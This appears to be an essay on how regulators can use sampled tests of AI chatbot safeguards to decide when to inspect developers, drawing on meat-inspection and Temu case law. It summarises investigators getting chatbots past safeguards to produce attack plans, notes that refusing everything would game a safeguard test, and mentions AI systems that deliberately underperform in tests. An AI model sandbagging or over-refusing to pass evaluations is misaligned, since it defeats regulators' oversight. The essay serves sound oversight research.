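# Using sampled test results to decide when to inspect an AI developer's safeguards

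## Safeguards, sampled tests and inspections

AI companies use safeguards to keep their systems from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a poison, and the company may close the account of a user who keeps asking. Governments increasingly want to know whether these measures are good enough, but a regulator cannot read every answer that a chatbot gives to millions of people or keep inspectors inside every company all year. It can instead put a limited number of requests to a system, look at the answers, and send inspectors where the answers are bad.

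RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, distinguishes in its glossary between a model, which is the trained neural network, and a system, which is a model that a company has built into something people can use. Several important safeguards sit outside the model, so a person who tests a chatbot through its ordinary website is testing all of them at once.

### The main safeguards and how they fail

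The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, sorts safeguards into three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop users who already have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

Developers can add some protection earlier, while making the model, by filtering dangerous material out of its training text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of its member companies' practices, gives two reasons why this is not enough. Much of the relevant knowledge also has good uses (vaccine developers need to understand a pathogen's biology, for example), so thorough filtering would ruin the model for legitimate work. And a model can sometimes develop a dangerous ability by combining pieces of material that each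 looked harmless.

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of declining harmful requests and reward the answers that human raters prefer. This changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so a request the training did not prepare it for may still draw out a harmful answer. Refusal training can also make the model turn away harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions, which the Frontier Model Forum calls over-refusal. A regulator has to account for over-refusal because a chatbot that refused everything would do very well on a test of its safeguards.

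Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that read what goes into the model and what comes out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a typical arrangement at a hypothetical developer. One classifier checks each request and rejects harmful ones before they reach the model. Another reads the request and the answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful. Both log what they block. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. If that threshold is too lenient, harmful answers get through, and if it is too strict, harmless users have their answers blocked. A smaller classifier is cheaper to run on every message but may be less accurate.

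Some companies have employees review conversations that the classifiers have flagged. People handle ambiguous cases better than programs do, but they are slow, there are too few of them, and they have to read private conversations.

Other safeguards concern the user. A developer can check identities, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, suspend or ban the worst users and report them to the police. An identity check reveals little about what a verified customer will ask later, and some forms of misuse are hard to spot even when a developer is monitoring for them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on AI risks. Safeguards also need maintenance, which means finding and repairing new weaknesses. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours and pays outsiders who report weaknesses. If this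 work lapses, safeguards that were adequate at release become inadequate even though they haven't changed.

Because each of these measures sometimes fails, developers combine them, a strategy known as defence in depth. This helps, but some failures remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things. It cites one initiative that collected over 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models violate their makers' policies. It also finds little evidence on how well safeguards work across the variety of real-world uses.

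Public documents do not fill that gap. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that act while a model is in use, catalogues what two large developers disclose. It reports that Anthropic publishes a usage policy with more than ten categories of harm and tells customers that its classifiers may refuse a request, but does not disclose the classifiers' thresholds. OpenAI offers other companies a toolkit for adding guardrails to their own applications, and those companies write the rules. An outsider who wants to know how well a product's safeguards work therefore has to test them. If they do badly, the company that built the application may be responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model.

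### Sampled tests and who runs them

In a sampled test, the tester defines a population of possible requests, draws a sample from it, gives the sampled requests to the system, and has a judge (a person or another AI model) mark each answer. An answer is a failure if the safeguards let through something they should have stopped. The failure rate is the share of requests in the whole population on which the safeguards fail, and the tester uses the sample to estimate it.

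Suppose, as a running example, that a regulator tests a chatbot with 300 hazardous requests, drawn from a much larger population of requests that the safeguards ought to stop. The regulator tolerates a failure rate of 1%, so it does not want to inspect if the safeguards fail on 1% or less of that population. Both figures are illustrative, and a regulator might tolerate far less where a single answer could help someone build a weapon. The 1% limit applies to the whole population, including the requests that nobody sent, so the 300 answers are only evidence about whether the safeguards meet it.

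The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how such tests work in practice, though it mainly covers tests of a model's capabilities. The institute gives the model sets of questions, and a second AI model grades the answers using a scoring guide written by domain experts. The institute first calibrates this grader against human scores. The method takes few enough resources to test models broadly, but it does not closely resemble how people use chatbots, and graders make mistakes, so the institute advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

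Red teaming is a different exercise, in which experts search for weaknesses. It covers fewer topics in more depth, and the institute notes that its red teams usually try each scenario only once. A successful search proves that a weakness exists but gives a poor idea of how common it is, because the experts chose their requests to expose weaknesses.

A recent American case was much closer to a hunt for weaknesses than to a sample. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence*. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that they ran one test per chatbot without the developers' knowledge. Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, yet the investigators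 got past them and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. This is serious evidence of weakness, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that the results hold only for the moment of testing, that four trials are too few to be statistically significant, and that the results can't be used to rank the platforms.

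Quite different bodies run tests of these kinds, and what they can do with a bad result differs accordingly.

- Regulators have legal powers over the companies they test. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, is one such body, with enforcement powers of its own.
- Government AI institutes have technical staff and often work with developers before a release, but they may lack any power to compel. techUK (2024), a trade association, stressed that the British institute is not a regulator.
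- Auditors check a company's claims against its records and practices. They may be public bodies, like GAO, or private firms of the sort for which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to build a profession.
- Journalists and campaign groups need nothing more than an ordinary account, and publicity is their only sanction. Press coverage also carries outside criticism further: TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* relayed one such verdict on OpenAI's protections for teenagers.

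A regulator can learn from a test that someone else ran, but it needs to know how the tester chose the requests and who judged the answers.

### Gate, signal and proof

The same 300 answers can serve three purposes, and much confusion about testing comes from sliding between them.

A test result used as a gate decides whether a system can be released. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design safe stand-in tasks, and try to get the system to perform them. If it can, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. Evaluators who conclude that a system is safe because it did not perform the tasks are assuming that they thought of every relevant danger, that the stand-ins resemble the dangerous tasks, and that they brought out everything the system can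 do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. Gates can also be based on safeguards instead of abilities. The AI Security Institute has suggested that thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness would make release decisions more transparent.

A test result used as a signal has to meet a much lower standard, because it only has to make a closer look worthwhile. The AI Security Institute has been piloting a tiered approach that uses results this way. It starts with light automated tests that take a few days to run. If they turn up something concerning or surprising, the institute spends a week or two on further work that includes manual probing. The most worrying cases go on to expert red teaming, which can take several weeks. The light tests have low accuracy, but this is tolerable because they are used to decide when and where to test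 more heavily. The institute acknowledges the risk that the light tests will miss something and nobody will run the heavier ones. A regulator can respond to a signal by inspecting the company, rather than by running more tests as the institute does.

Proof is the most demanding use of a test result, because the result itself would have to establish that the developer has breached its duty. The institute considers the science too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, and claiming that a test has shown a company to be in breach raises a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and company governance. Even rigorous tests of a model or system in isolation cannot settle every claim about how all of these work together.

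The consequences of an error also differ in each case. When a test result used as a gate is wrong, a dangerous system is released or a sound one is held back. When a result used as proof is wrong, a company is punished for something it didn't do. When a result used as a signal raises a false alarm, inspectors spend time on a company that is in order. That error is less serious, which is the main reason a regulator may act on a signal while the evidence is still weak.

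### Failure and fault

A failure is one bad answer, while a fault exists when the developer's safeguards as a whole fall short of what its duty requires. We therefore can't call something a fault without a duty to measure the safeguards against.

Duties of this kind are still developing. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold the companies to account. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers turn such commitments and their usage policies into explicit safeguard requirements, then gather evidence that the safeguards meet them, and keep reassessing.

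Whether a failed test shows a breach depends on how the requirement is worded. If safeguards must prevent every instance of a harmful answer, one failure is a breach, and judging by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, every developer is probably in breach. Clymer and colleagues instead require the expected harm from misuse to stay below a stated threshold. Under that requirement, or a duty to take reasonable care, a failure does not necessarily mean the developer is at fault. The harmful answer may be one of the few that get past well-built safeguards. It may also have counted towards a safeguard that a test of single answers cannot detect, such as a ban after several suspicious requests. Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer assess account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts produce erratic results.

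One company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators could not determine from outside whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

A developer's safeguards can also be faulty without causing a failure in the sample. The developer may have let its monitoring lapse, or have no plan for repairing weaknesses after release, and its chatbot may still handle all 300 requests well on the day of the test. The filter may be missing from one product that the regulator did not test.

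This gap leads to two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alarm about a developer whose safeguards have no fault, and a missed fault is one that the sampled test does not reveal.

### From sample to response

In the running example, events follow a fixed order.

1. Sample. The regulator defines the population of hazardous requests, draws 300 of them and puts them to the chatbot.
2. Score. A judge marks each answer, and the regulator counts the failures.
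3. Alarm. The regulator compares the count with a trigger threshold, the rule it set beforehand about which results lead to a closer look. A result that crosses the threshold is an alarm.
4. Targeted inspection. Inspectors examine this developer's safeguards, records and staff in search of the alarm's cause, with as much access as the case requires.
5. Finding. The regulator decides whether there is a fault.
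6. Response. It closes the case, orders repairs or imposes a penalty, depending on the finding.

The regulator should not speak of "fault" before the fifth step, because until then it knows only about failures, some of which may be the judge's mistakes. Inspectors may find that a filter had been down for a week, that a customer had configured the product badly, that the developer had noticed the weakness and repaired it before the inspection, or that nobody at the company was checking the safeguards. Any of these could explain the same number of failures, and the regulator would respond to each quite differently.

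If the sampled tests trigger no alarm, there is no targeted inspection, and a fault that the sample missed stays hidden unless a routine inspection finds it. A regulator schedules routine inspections or assigns them at random, without needing an alarm.

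## Why a failed sample is a reason to look and not a finding of fault

When a sample comes out badly, a regulator may want to go straight to a penalty. The argument for inspecting first has four premises.

1. A developer's duty is usually to have adequate safeguards, and adequate safeguards still let some failures through.
2. The same number of failures can come from a fault, from an isolated gap in otherwise sound safeguards, from a judge's mistakes or from chance.
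3. The sample alone often cannot tell these apart.
4. An inspection can, and it costs less than a wrong penalty or a missed fault.

If all four premises hold, the regulator should respond to a bad result by inspecting. But each premise has exceptions, and some are serious enough to reverse the conclusion.

### Outcome duties and process duties

An outcome duty requires a result, such as keeping a chatbot's failure rate below 1% or ensuring it never produces a certain kind of image. A process duty requires a company to do something properly, such as assessing its risks or maintaining its filters. Many duties mix the two. For example, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as the sale of illegal goods. "Effective" concerns results, but "reasonable" and "proportionate"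 allow for some illegal goods getting through.

One objection to the first premise is that some outputs are unlawful every time they occur. American meat law has rules of both kinds, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), a federal appeals court ruling. Beef that carries a disease-causing strain of E. coli counts as adulterated, and inspectors must refuse to pass it. Raw beef that carries Salmonella is legal to sell, because ordinary cooking kills the bacterium. (In shrimp, another court has treated Salmonella as an adulterant in its own right.)

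The objection is correct about outputs that the law forbids a chatbot from ever producing. One confirmed example is a breach, and the regulator can establish it without an inspection. A positive E. coli test likewise means that the meat cannot be sold, but it doesn't show how the bacteria got there or whether the plant's controls are poor. A regulator has to know both before it can order a sensible repair. A regulator that tests for prohibited outputs should count them separately from the rest of its sample, because even one has a legal consequence that an ordinary failure lacks.

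Lawmakers could extend the absolute rule to every kind of failure, which would make the first premise false in every case. But a developer could then protect itself most easily by making its models refuse requests they should answer.

### Six failures and four explanations

Suppose the chatbot in the running example fails on 6 of the 300 requests. At the tolerated rate of 1%, a sample of this size would contain three failures on average. Any of the explanations below would be consistent with this result.

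| Explanation | How it produces six failures | What the regulator can check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The safeguards fail on exactly 1% of the population, and the sample happens to contain too many of those requests. At that rate, about 8% of samples contain six failures or more. | Draw a second sample |
| Judge's mistakes | Three answers are real failures, and the judge has wrongly marked three acceptable ones. | Have experts reread the six answers |
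| Isolated gap | The filter misreads one file format, and all six failures involve it. | Send more requests in that format |
| Fault | Nobody has updated the filter for months, and nobody at the company has noticed. | Confirm that the failures continue, without learning why |

The regulator can and should deal with chance and scoring mistakes itself before it sends anyone to the developer. This is why the third premise includes the word "often". More testing helps much less in telling an isolated gap from a fault. It can reveal that the failures cluster in one file format, but the answers would look the same whether the developer missed that format despite sensible checks or never checked anything.

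Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, give another reason to look inside a model. A "black-box" test shows only what goes into a model and what comes out. It cannot cover everything the model might produce, because the model can behave differently in different products. With access to the model's internal workings, evaluators could search directly for hidden weaknesses, such as a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour).

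Tlaie and Farrell's proposal is aimed mainly at the model. Inspectors would probably learn more about a neglected filter or an understaffed review team from logs and interviews. Tlaie and Farrell also concede that developers themselves have limited insight into how their models work. An inspection may therefore end without finding a cause, so the fourth premise is safer as a claim about most failures than about all of them.

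### Salmonella samples in Supreme Beef

American meat regulators once had a rule that treated bad samples as a finding of fault, but the Supreme Beef ruling struck it down. The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) introduced the rule in 1996. Every meat and poultry plant had to have a plan for controlling hazards, and FSIS tested the finished meat for Salmonella. Raw ground beef passed if no more than 7.5% of samples were positive, a limit FSIS had based on its estimate of how common Salmonella was nationally. Under the rule, failing three consecutive sets of tests counted as failing to maintain sanitary conditions and an adequate plan. FSIS would then withdraw its inspectors, and a plant cannot legally sell meat that they have not passed.

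Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, had 47% of its samples test positive in the first set, which began in November 1998, and 20.8% in the second. The company disputed the measurement, saying its own tests of parallel samples had found only 7.5%. FSIS rejected the appeal but postponed the third set by 60 days because the company had committed to installing a hot-water source on its processing lines. It withdrew the extension after learning that the company was only considering the installation. When the third set also went badly, FSIS decided to suspend inspection, and Supreme Beef sued.

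The company argued that the Salmonella had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought. USDA did not dispute this, but argued that its authority also covered the condition of incoming meat. It admitted that a bad result could reflect either weak controls at the plant or unusually contaminated raw material. The Dallas Observer's *Sour Victory*, a local report on the case, describes the plant as clean by all indications and the meat it bought as approved by USDA itself.

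The court ruled for the company. The statute let USDA act against insanitary conditions that make meat harmful while a plant is preparing it, and the court read this as excluding the condition of the meat when it arrived. It held the performance standard invalid because the standard regulated what the plant bought. FSIS had also measured only the meat that left the grinder, with no baseline for the meat that came in, so it could not tell from the results how much contamination the plant had added.

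The ruling on samples as evidence is narrower than the outcome might suggest. The lower court had reasoned that Salmonella tests do not necessarily evaluate conditions in a plant and so cannot support a finding against it. Supreme Beef went further and claimed, in effect, that USDA could never test finished meat for a legally permitted bacterium as a proxy for those conditions. The Fifth Circuit called this an oversimplification, but it also doubted USDA's claims about how well the Salmonella proxy worked. It did not decide how much a better-designed test could prove. Much of the reasoning depends on the wording of one statute, so an AI regulator can learn more from the problem the court identified than from the rule it laid down.

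After the ruling, FSIS could no longer close a plant merely for exceeding the Salmonella standard, as CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. It kept taking samples, but two failed sets would now lead to an immediate in-depth review of the plant's food safety systems, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. Agriculture Secretary Ann Veneman maintained that USDA could still close a plant that broke the law itself.

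Just Food, a trade publication, reports that after a third failed set, officers assess the plant's systems as a whole. If they find that a problem remains, FSIS can give the plant 30 days to reassess its plan, order a fourth set of tests or begin enforcement. The agency may also review the suppliers of a grinder that fails repeatedly, which partly answers the question on which the old rule failed.

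The poultry programme uses samples similarly. According to The National Provisioner's *FSIS announces plans for Category 3 poultry establishments*, under instructions from 2018 a plant that exceeds the standard will usually undergo a risk evaluation, possibly followed by a full food safety assessment, and FSIS starts its response within four weeks. Even before a plant exceeds the standard, once its results pass half the permitted level, inspectors tell its managers that control of Salmonella is variable and that the plant may fail, under FSIS's *Performance Standards Salmonella Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products*.

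A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model is somewhat like the grinder. Its product may do badly because of its own filters or because of the model it bought. An AI regulator could sometimes get the baseline that FSIS lacked by sending the same requests to the underlying model without the company's additions and comparing the two failure rates.

### When the sample is enough

One objection to the third premise is that a large, well-drawn sample may establish a breach by itself. Bad luck could not explain Supreme Beef's 47%, for example.

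Suppose a law set a maximum failure rate of 1% for a defined population of requests. A regulator draws 3,000 requests at random from that population and finds 150 failures, a rate of 5%, and experts confirm the scoring. If the true rate were 1%, a sample would almost never contain that many failures by chance. The failures might still come from an isolated gap or from general neglect, but under this law the developer is at fault either way, because its safeguards did not deliver the required result.

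The objection therefore succeeds for an outcome duty with a numerical limit, provided that the regulator sampled the population the law names and the accused company is legally responsible for whatever caused the failures. Even a result of 47% was not enough to establish that responsibility. An inspection would still help to find the right repair and decide how severe the penalty should be, but the regulator could find the company at fault before inspecting.

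### Mystery shopping on Temu

The European Commission's case against Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, involved a process duty under the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services diligently. The Commission opened formal proceedings in October 2024, and an independent testing organisation did mystery shopping for it, buying goods as an ordinary customer would and then testing them. In July 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that shoppers were very likely to find non-compliant products on the site, according to The Star's *EU says Temu in breach of rules* (2025). In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million.

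The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) contains this reasoning. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Temu's 2024 risk assessment had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods.

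The breach was therefore in the assessment. The purchases gave the Commission something to compare it with. If a tester could find so many dangerous chargers, a diligent company could have found them too. The Commission gave no exact percentages and referred to "selected" chargers, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for the whole site. The Commission hardly needed that rate to show this breach, because a rough measurement is enough to show that a company has badly underestimated a risk, as long as the measured risk is much higher than the company's estimate.

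The sample was also only part of the evidence. The Commission had Temu's assessment reports, its replies to two formal requests for information, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities that supported the sample's findings in the same product categories. The mystery shopping did not start the investigation either. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that complaints from BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, helped to trigger it. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems.

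The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to remedy the first breach. Temu will carry out a risk analysis specific to its own site, use reliable metrics to check whether its measures work, and produce an interim assessment within four months.

In November the European Commission brought a second charge, this time about the measures themselves. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists ineffective product controls, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. Temu disputes these preliminary findings and could face a further fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Hancock's Dow Jones report, *EU verwarnt Temu erneut wegen des Vertriebs illegaler Produkte*.

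No mystery shopper could learn the details of the second charge from a charger. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it receives. Temu also often fails to follow up its own spot checks, and it punishes individual stores instead of the trader behind them, so a trader who loses one store can keep selling through others.

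In July 2025 the Commission claimed only that Temu's inaccurate assessment "may" have led to inadequate measures (quoted in Euronews, 2025). It brought a charge on that point 16 months later, when it could describe what was wrong with the controls.

AI developers also write assessments of their own risks. If a developer describes its filter as highly reliable in an assessment, but the filter misses a fifth of the hazardous requests in a sample, the regulator has reason to doubt the assessment as well as the filter. The regulator would still have to read the assessment and ask how the developer reached its claim before calling the assessment careless.

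### Whether this rewards carelessness

A duty to have adequate safeguards sounds weaker than a duty to prevent harm, and a careless developer might hope to explain away every bad result. Food safety campaigners make a similar complaint about meat regulation. Farm Forward's *How the USDA & the US Poultry Industry Fail to Protect Americans* (2025) objects that USDA's standards permit significant Salmonella contamination in poultry. It attributes 1.28 million US illnesses and 238 deaths a year to Salmonella, and at least a quarter of the infections to the poultry industry.

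FSIS based the passing mark in its old beef standard on national prevalence, so a dirtier industry would have received an easier mark. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it set its tolerated rate at whatever was normal among developers.

The tolerated rate determines when the regulator inspects, and the duty determines what it may find when it does. A regulator can therefore be slow to inspect and still enforce the duty strictly. Temu's €200 million fine for doing an assessment badly shows that breaching a process duty can bring a large penalty. Inspections also tend to favour careful developers, because a company that has been checking its filters has records of the checks.

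This reply depends on what inspectors accept. FSIS gave Supreme Beef extra time in return for a promise of new equipment, which the company had not decided to install. If regulators regularly closed cases because of such promises, careless developers would benefit and the objection would be right. A regulator can guard against this by checking that promised repairs have been made and by treating a second alarm with the same cause more seriously, since the developer already knew about the weakness.

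### What it costs to look first

The fourth premise compares costs, and some invented numbers help to show when it holds. Let an inspection cost 1 unit. A wrong penalty does 20 units of harm, and a fault that the regulator ignores does 30. If there is a fault, it does 2 units of harm while the inspection is under way. Let *p* be the probability, given the alarm, that the developer is at fault. The average costs are then:

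- 30*p* for ignoring the alarm
- 1 + 2*p* for inspecting first
- 20(1 − *p*) for penalising the developer at once

Inspecting is the cheapest of these when *p* is between about 4% and 86%. Below that range, a fault is too unlikely to justify the cost of a visit, and above it, the regulator is already nearly certain that there is one. The calculation assumes that an inspection always finds the truth, which favours inspecting, and that a penalty ends the harm immediately, which favours penalising.

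Delay can change the answer considerably. If a fault does 20 units of harm during the inspection instead of 2, the expected loss from inspecting is 1 + 20*p*, which is the lowest of the options only when *p* is between 10% and about 48%. This is the best objection to the fourth premise, and the Temu case gives it some support. Almost 19 months passed between the opening of proceedings and the fine, and customers could keep buying chargers throughout. An AI system helping people build weapons could do a great deal of damage in that time.

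The four-week limit in the poultry programme suggests that inspections need not be so slow. A regulator with the necessary powers can also ask for a temporary measure, such as switching off one feature while inspectors work. If the failed sample was a false alarm, the developer has lost some business for a few weeks, which is easier to put right than a public finding that it broke the law.

The EU law principle of proportionality can guide the choice between these steps. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective, and it is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The paper covers how much testing a regulator may demand of AI developers, but the same principle applies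 to what a regulator does with the results. If an inspection would protect the public as well as an immediate penalty would, the penalty is hard to justify as necessary. If harm is severe and continuing, an inspection alone is less effective, and stronger measures become easier to defend.

The argument also fails if inspectors cannot access the evidence. If the developer's lawyers give a presentation but inspectors see no logs, the visit costs 1 unit and leaves *p* unchanged.

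### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose instead that the chatbot handles all 300 requests correctly. This is evidence that the safeguards work, because if they failed on 1% of the requests in the population, a sample of 300 would show no failures only about one time in twenty. But a developer would need several further assumptions to present the result as proof that its safeguards are adequate, and none of them are needed to conclude from a harmful answer that the safeguards let it through.

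Tests of safeguards depend on the same assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart identify in tests of what models can do. The testers must have thought of the requests that real abusers would send, the stand-ins they use for dangerous requests must be a good guide to the real ones, and they must have tried as hard as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart think such assumptions could be justified for misuse by people, if evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act autonomously, which may find routes to harm that no human considered or deliberately underperform in tests.

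The missing baseline in Supreme Beef is also a problem when testing AI safeguards. A grinder with poor hygiene could have passed the Salmonella test by buying unusually clean meat. Similarly, a chatbot with weak safeguards can produce no harmful answers because its underlying model knows too little to be dangerous. Those safeguards might fail as soon as the developer installs a more capable model.

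Barnett and Thiergart would have evaluators run the tests even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but would not let anyone use those results to argue that a system is safe. Developers that rely on a clean result would have to publish the assumptions behind it, defend them and submit them to outside experts. If the justification were inadequate, regulators could halt further development. A regulator needs much less justification than this to decide where to send inspectors, but it is reasonable to demand it of a company that cites 300 good answers as a reason not to be inspected.

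## What to sample and how many tests to run

A failure rate describes a particular population of requests. A claim that a chatbot fails 2% of the time could cover everything its users type in a month, only attempts to get around its safeguards, or only Polish-language questions about explosives. These rates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a regulator should choose the population before working out how many requests to send.

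### Ordinary use and hostile use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's records to measure how often ChatGPT's answers broke the company's rules in everyday conversations. About 16 in every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, helped with violent wrongdoing. A random sample of 300 answers would contain no such failure about 95% of the time. OpenAI also keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. On those, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers in the same category 2.9% of the time, roughly 180 times as often.

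Both figures can be right, because the rate in ordinary use depends on the users as well as the safeguards. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hazardous and the safeguards fail on 5% of those. Then only one answer in 20,000 is a failure, and the developer could truthfully advertise that its chatbot behaves well 99.995% of the time. The rate in ordinary use helps a regulator estimate how much harm a chatbot is doing, but the rate on hazardous requests is better evidence about the safeguards themselves, so the running example uses it.

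Hazardous requests also vary in how hard the user tries to get an answer. A bored teenager may ask bluntly how to make a bomb and give up after one refusal, while a determined attacker will invent a cover story or split the question into innocent-looking parts. If a regulator samples only blunt requests, the failure rate it measures doesn't apply to determined attackers.

### Languages, versions and weeks

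A regulator can narrow the population further, to one hazard, language, product, model version or period. This is often worthwhile because an overall rate can hide a very bad result in a small group. For instance, a language that accounts for 0.5% of hazardous requests could have no working safeguards while the overall rate stayed under 1%. A random sample of 300 would contain one or two requests in that language on average, and more than a fifth of such samples would contain none.

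Model versions cause arguments because companies replace their models so often. After GAO's covert tests, OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reran them on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK, the newer model generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives, though GAO's report did not independently verify this. Even if OpenAI is right, rerunning old requests is probably too easy a test, because an investigator trying to get past a safeguard chooses each request based on the previous answer. Someone attacking the newer model would adapt their requests to its answers.

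Results can also change while the model version stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that they often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI had adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so the researchers could not isolate the cause. A sample from one week in March therefore gives a regulator weak evidence about June.

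Once the regulator has chosen a population, it needs a sampling frame, which is the list of requests, or the procedure for generating them, from which the sample is drawn. A request missing from the frame cannot be selected, however large the sample. Williams and colleagues had an unusually good frame in ChatGPT's own records, but they left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat. Nobody has a complete list of hostile requests, so testers have to assemble a frame from known attacks, past incidents and experts' ideas. They should record how they did this, because the failure rate they measure applies only to requests that their procedure could have produced.

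### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every request in the frame has the same chance of being selected. The share of failures in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the frame, and the tester can calculate how far off that estimate is likely to be.

A stratified sample first divides the frame into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each one. This lets the tester examine a small group properly. Imagine that 90% of hazardous requests are in English and 10% are in other languages, and that the regulator draws 150 from each group. It finds one failure in English and 18 in the other languages. The raw total is 19 failures in 300, or 6.3%, but that exaggerates the overall rate because the regulator deliberately drew too many requests from the weaker group. To correct this, it multiplies each group's rate by the group's share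 of the population:

0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.8%

The regulator now estimates that the safeguards fail on 1.8% of all requests and about 12% of requests in other languages. A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 30 requests in those languages.

A targeted sample consists of requests the tester picked because they seemed likely to get past the safeguards. Like red teaming, it can prove that a weakness exists but can't provide a failure rate for any wider population.

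OpenAI's challenging prompts show how a targeted sample can mislead as a measure of ordinary use. None of the four models that Williams and colleagues compared failed on the prompts about extremism, so that test showed no change. Across the same four models, the rate of extremist content in real conversations went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 answers. For violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe answers to the challenging prompts rose from 2.1% with GPT-5.2 to 2.9% with GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use fell from about 25 to 16 per 100,000.

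Testers can sometimes concentrate on suspicious requests and still estimate a rate. They need to know how much more likely each request was to be selected than under random sampling, so they can weight the results to correct the bias, as in the language example. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for very rare failures. It doesn't work when an expert invents the requests, because invented requests have no selection probabilities to use as weights.

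A regulator could reasonably use both a random or stratified sample to measure the failure rate and a targeted sample to look for dangers too rare for the first to find. It should report the two results separately, because a single percentage calculated from 250 random requests and 50 expert attacks would not be the failure rate for any real population of requests.

### The number of tests

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent requests produce no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after a sample with no failures. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n*, so it is about 1% for 300 tests.

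The same formula gives the number of tests a regulator needs to have a good chance of seeing a rare failure at least once.

| True failure rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Chance that 300 tests include a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 3% |

Population size isn't in this table because it hardly matters. A random sample of 300 is roughly as informative for a billion requests as for a million.

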